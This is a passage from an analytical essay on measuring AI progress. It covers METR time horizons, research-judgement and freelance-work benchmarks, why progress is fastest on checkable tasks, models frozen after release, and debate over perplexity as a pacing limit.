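Individual estimates are much less certain than the trend. Cotra (2026) writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that in January she expected a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February with an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and she decided her forecast had been much too low. But the 95 percent interval for that estimate ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR had few tasks long enough for the model to fail. The 27 hours METR reported in November is close to her original forecast, though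 the change of tasks makes the comparison rough.

Finding harder tasks is expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two specialists attempt each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars. As a result, a model can reach the top of a test before anyone has built the next one. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours. A graph of such scores that left out "at least" would show a plateau caused by the test.

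### Choosing experiments and doing freelance work

Research requires choosing experiments as well as solving given problems. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models make these choices on eight open-ended AI research problems. The model decided what to try and drew conclusions, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Every model used the same agent, so programming skill didn't affect the comparison. At least two of 24 human experts attempted each problem, and the best human attempt set the standard.

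The best expert needed 2.3 times as much computing power as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95 percent interval 1.15 to 4.37), and each of the expert's attempts cost about 30 times as much. The efficiency of the best models has doubled every 3 months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that, but their final scores show no such acceleration.

Both trends can be right. Suppose a researcher's remaining error shrinks with computing power at an exponent of 0.1. Choices that cut that error by 10 percent then achieve what would otherwise take 2.9 times as much computing power. When the learning curve is shallow, small gains in the result look like large gains in efficiency. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that every measure of AI ability has this problem, because none has steps of equal size. Whether progress is slowing down near the human level may then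 depend on the measure used.

The Remote Labor Index avoids some of this by comparing finished work. Mazeika and colleagues (2025) built it from projects that clients had paid freelance professionals to do, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Judges decide whether a reasonable client would find an AI agent's work at least as good as the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent passed on 2.5 percent of projects. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, and about 21 percent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

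An agent whose work was exactly as good as the professionals' would pass half the time if judges never declared a tie. The best agent still scores below that, so results on freelance work do not yet show whether AI systems will stop at the human level. The index also could not measure how far beyond that level they go, because its scores stop at 100 percent.

### Why progress is fastest where answers can be checked

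AI systems have passed the human level first in board games, mathematics and programming, where a program can check an answer. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. The acceleration roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and with more reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found acceleration in three of the several measures it examined, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that can't be checked automatically.

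METR's newer tests support the warning. METR asked models to design evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) found a similar weakness by asking models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers on 60 percent of the pairs, where guessing would give 50. The paper estimates that another researcher would agree on 77 percent. However, a test of this kind could never reveal a superhuman judge, because a model that saw a flaw all the researchers had missed would lose a point for it.

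TASTE and TasteVal both concern research judgement, but Opus 5.5 beat the experts on TasteVal. The results may differ because an experiment soon produces a score, whereas it takes longer to learn whether a proposal was worth pursuing.

The same model does both mathematics and philosophy, with the same hardware and learning rule, so its size and general design can't easily explain why it is superhuman at one and mediocre at the other. The task account doesn't explain the gap either, since people are better than the models at judging arguments and proposals, so those tasks leave room for improvement. The largest difference is in the feedback. Similarly, Go professionals began to improve after they got a program that could score any move.

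Reliable feedback seems to matter more than the quantity of information. A model learning to predict text receives a correction at every token. In reinforcement learning, it may work through tens of thousands of tokens before receiving a single signal of success or failure. If it succeeds 5 percent of the time, that signal carries only about 0.3 bits on average. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that moving from text prediction to reinforcement learning reduces the information available per hour of training by a factor of a thousand to a million. Models have nevertheless improved fastest in the subjects where developers use reinforcement learning most.

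Design still determines how much feedback a learner needs. Researchers acquire decent judgement from a few dozen projects, with slow and unreliable feedback on each, but existing models apparently cannot. Developers could try to give models better feedback on research, or build a learner that needs as little feedback as a person does. Either would probably raise the plateau.

### Models that stop learning when released

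Most AI models learn nothing permanent after release. A model can use what it reads during a conversation, but its weights stay the same. *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* argues that such fixed skills are not general intelligence, since nearly every job requires people to adapt.

The essay's main example is AlphaStar, a Google DeepMind program for the video game StarCraft II. AlphaStar imitated human games and then practised against itself for the equivalent of 60,000 years. The essay assumes, very generously, that a human professional needs 23 years of practice, which still makes people more than 2,500 times as fast at learning the game. AlphaStar reached the top league, but its win rate there levelled off. Some leading players suspect that the league was so small that its members played the program repeatedly and learned how to beat it. This is only a conjecture,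 but it would mean that the program plateaued because its opponents kept learning after it had stopped.

AI systems can still improve from one model to the next when no model learns after its release. Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of about five hours, and its successor, released two and a half months later, had one of about 12 hours. Neither learned from its work after release, so the best available performance rises when a better model comes out and stays flat until the next one.

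The staircase is weaker evidence for an unbounded learner than a single rising curve would be. Engineers design each new model, choose its data and correct the last one's faults, so the system that improves includes the company as well as its models. The series resembles Hall's scientific community, which advances even though each member levels off.

The flat steps between releases matter most when the world changes quickly or the useful knowledge is private. An opponent who finds a weakness in a frozen model can exploit it until the next release, as happened with KataGo. A model used at a law firm for a month won't retain the firm's habits unless it saves notes. The continual-learning methods that Sutton and others are developing would remove this limit, but the results in mathematics show that a system can surpass people without them.

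The essay also predicted that scaling would run out. It cites Toby Ord's calculation that another increase in reinforcement learning as large as the one developers had already made would take five times the world's yearly electricity. A limit on reinforcement learning would not stop progress if another training method began to improve, and OpenAI's figures for text prediction suggest that this happened in 2026.

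### Perplexity as a yardstick

In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that AI companies compare their models by how well they predict text. He suggested that the companies agree not to pass certain levels until they can understand and monitor the models well enough.

A language model gives every possible next token a probability. If it gives the actual next token a probability of 50 percent, its loss on that token is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69, and if it gives 10 percent, the loss is about 2.3. The average loss over a long text is the log-perplexity, also called the pretraining loss because developers measure it after the first stage of training, before reinforcement learning. The last column below converts Pachocki's figures to a typical probability for the correct token, assuming he uses natural logarithms.

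| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. At the new rate, the loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.69 in a little over five months. The test text is a fairly small sample of OpenAI's own code, and Ord has suggested that the shape of the curve could be an artefact of measurement.

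Loss doesn't capture much of what makes recent models capable. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a broader index of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports that loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. OpenAI's models learned to reason during that period, but loss alone would suggest they had reached a plateau.

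In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov measured this effect in models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same loss, ability rose about half as fast as it did among the best models overall (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same is true of the leading companies' models, a limit on loss could at most halve the speed of progress.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve, which also falls over time, and called loss an excellent research tool. But he argued that a limit on loss would leave out reinforcement learning, encourage companies to rely on it more, and be easy to game. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example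 of gaming. A model that never used the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to any text containing that letter.

Loss also has a floor, since nobody can predict every word another person will write. Pachocki lists the unknown height of this floor among the problems with his proposal. The fall from 0.99 to 0.76 on OpenAI's test text removed 59 percent of the removable loss if the floor is 0.6, but only a third if it is 0.3.

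A model whose loss is near the floor could still become much more capable. Suppose that predicting one token in 10,000 requires understanding a difficult proof. A model that raised the probability it gives those tokens from 1 to 90 percent would have learned a great deal of mathematics, but its average loss would fall by less than 0.0005.
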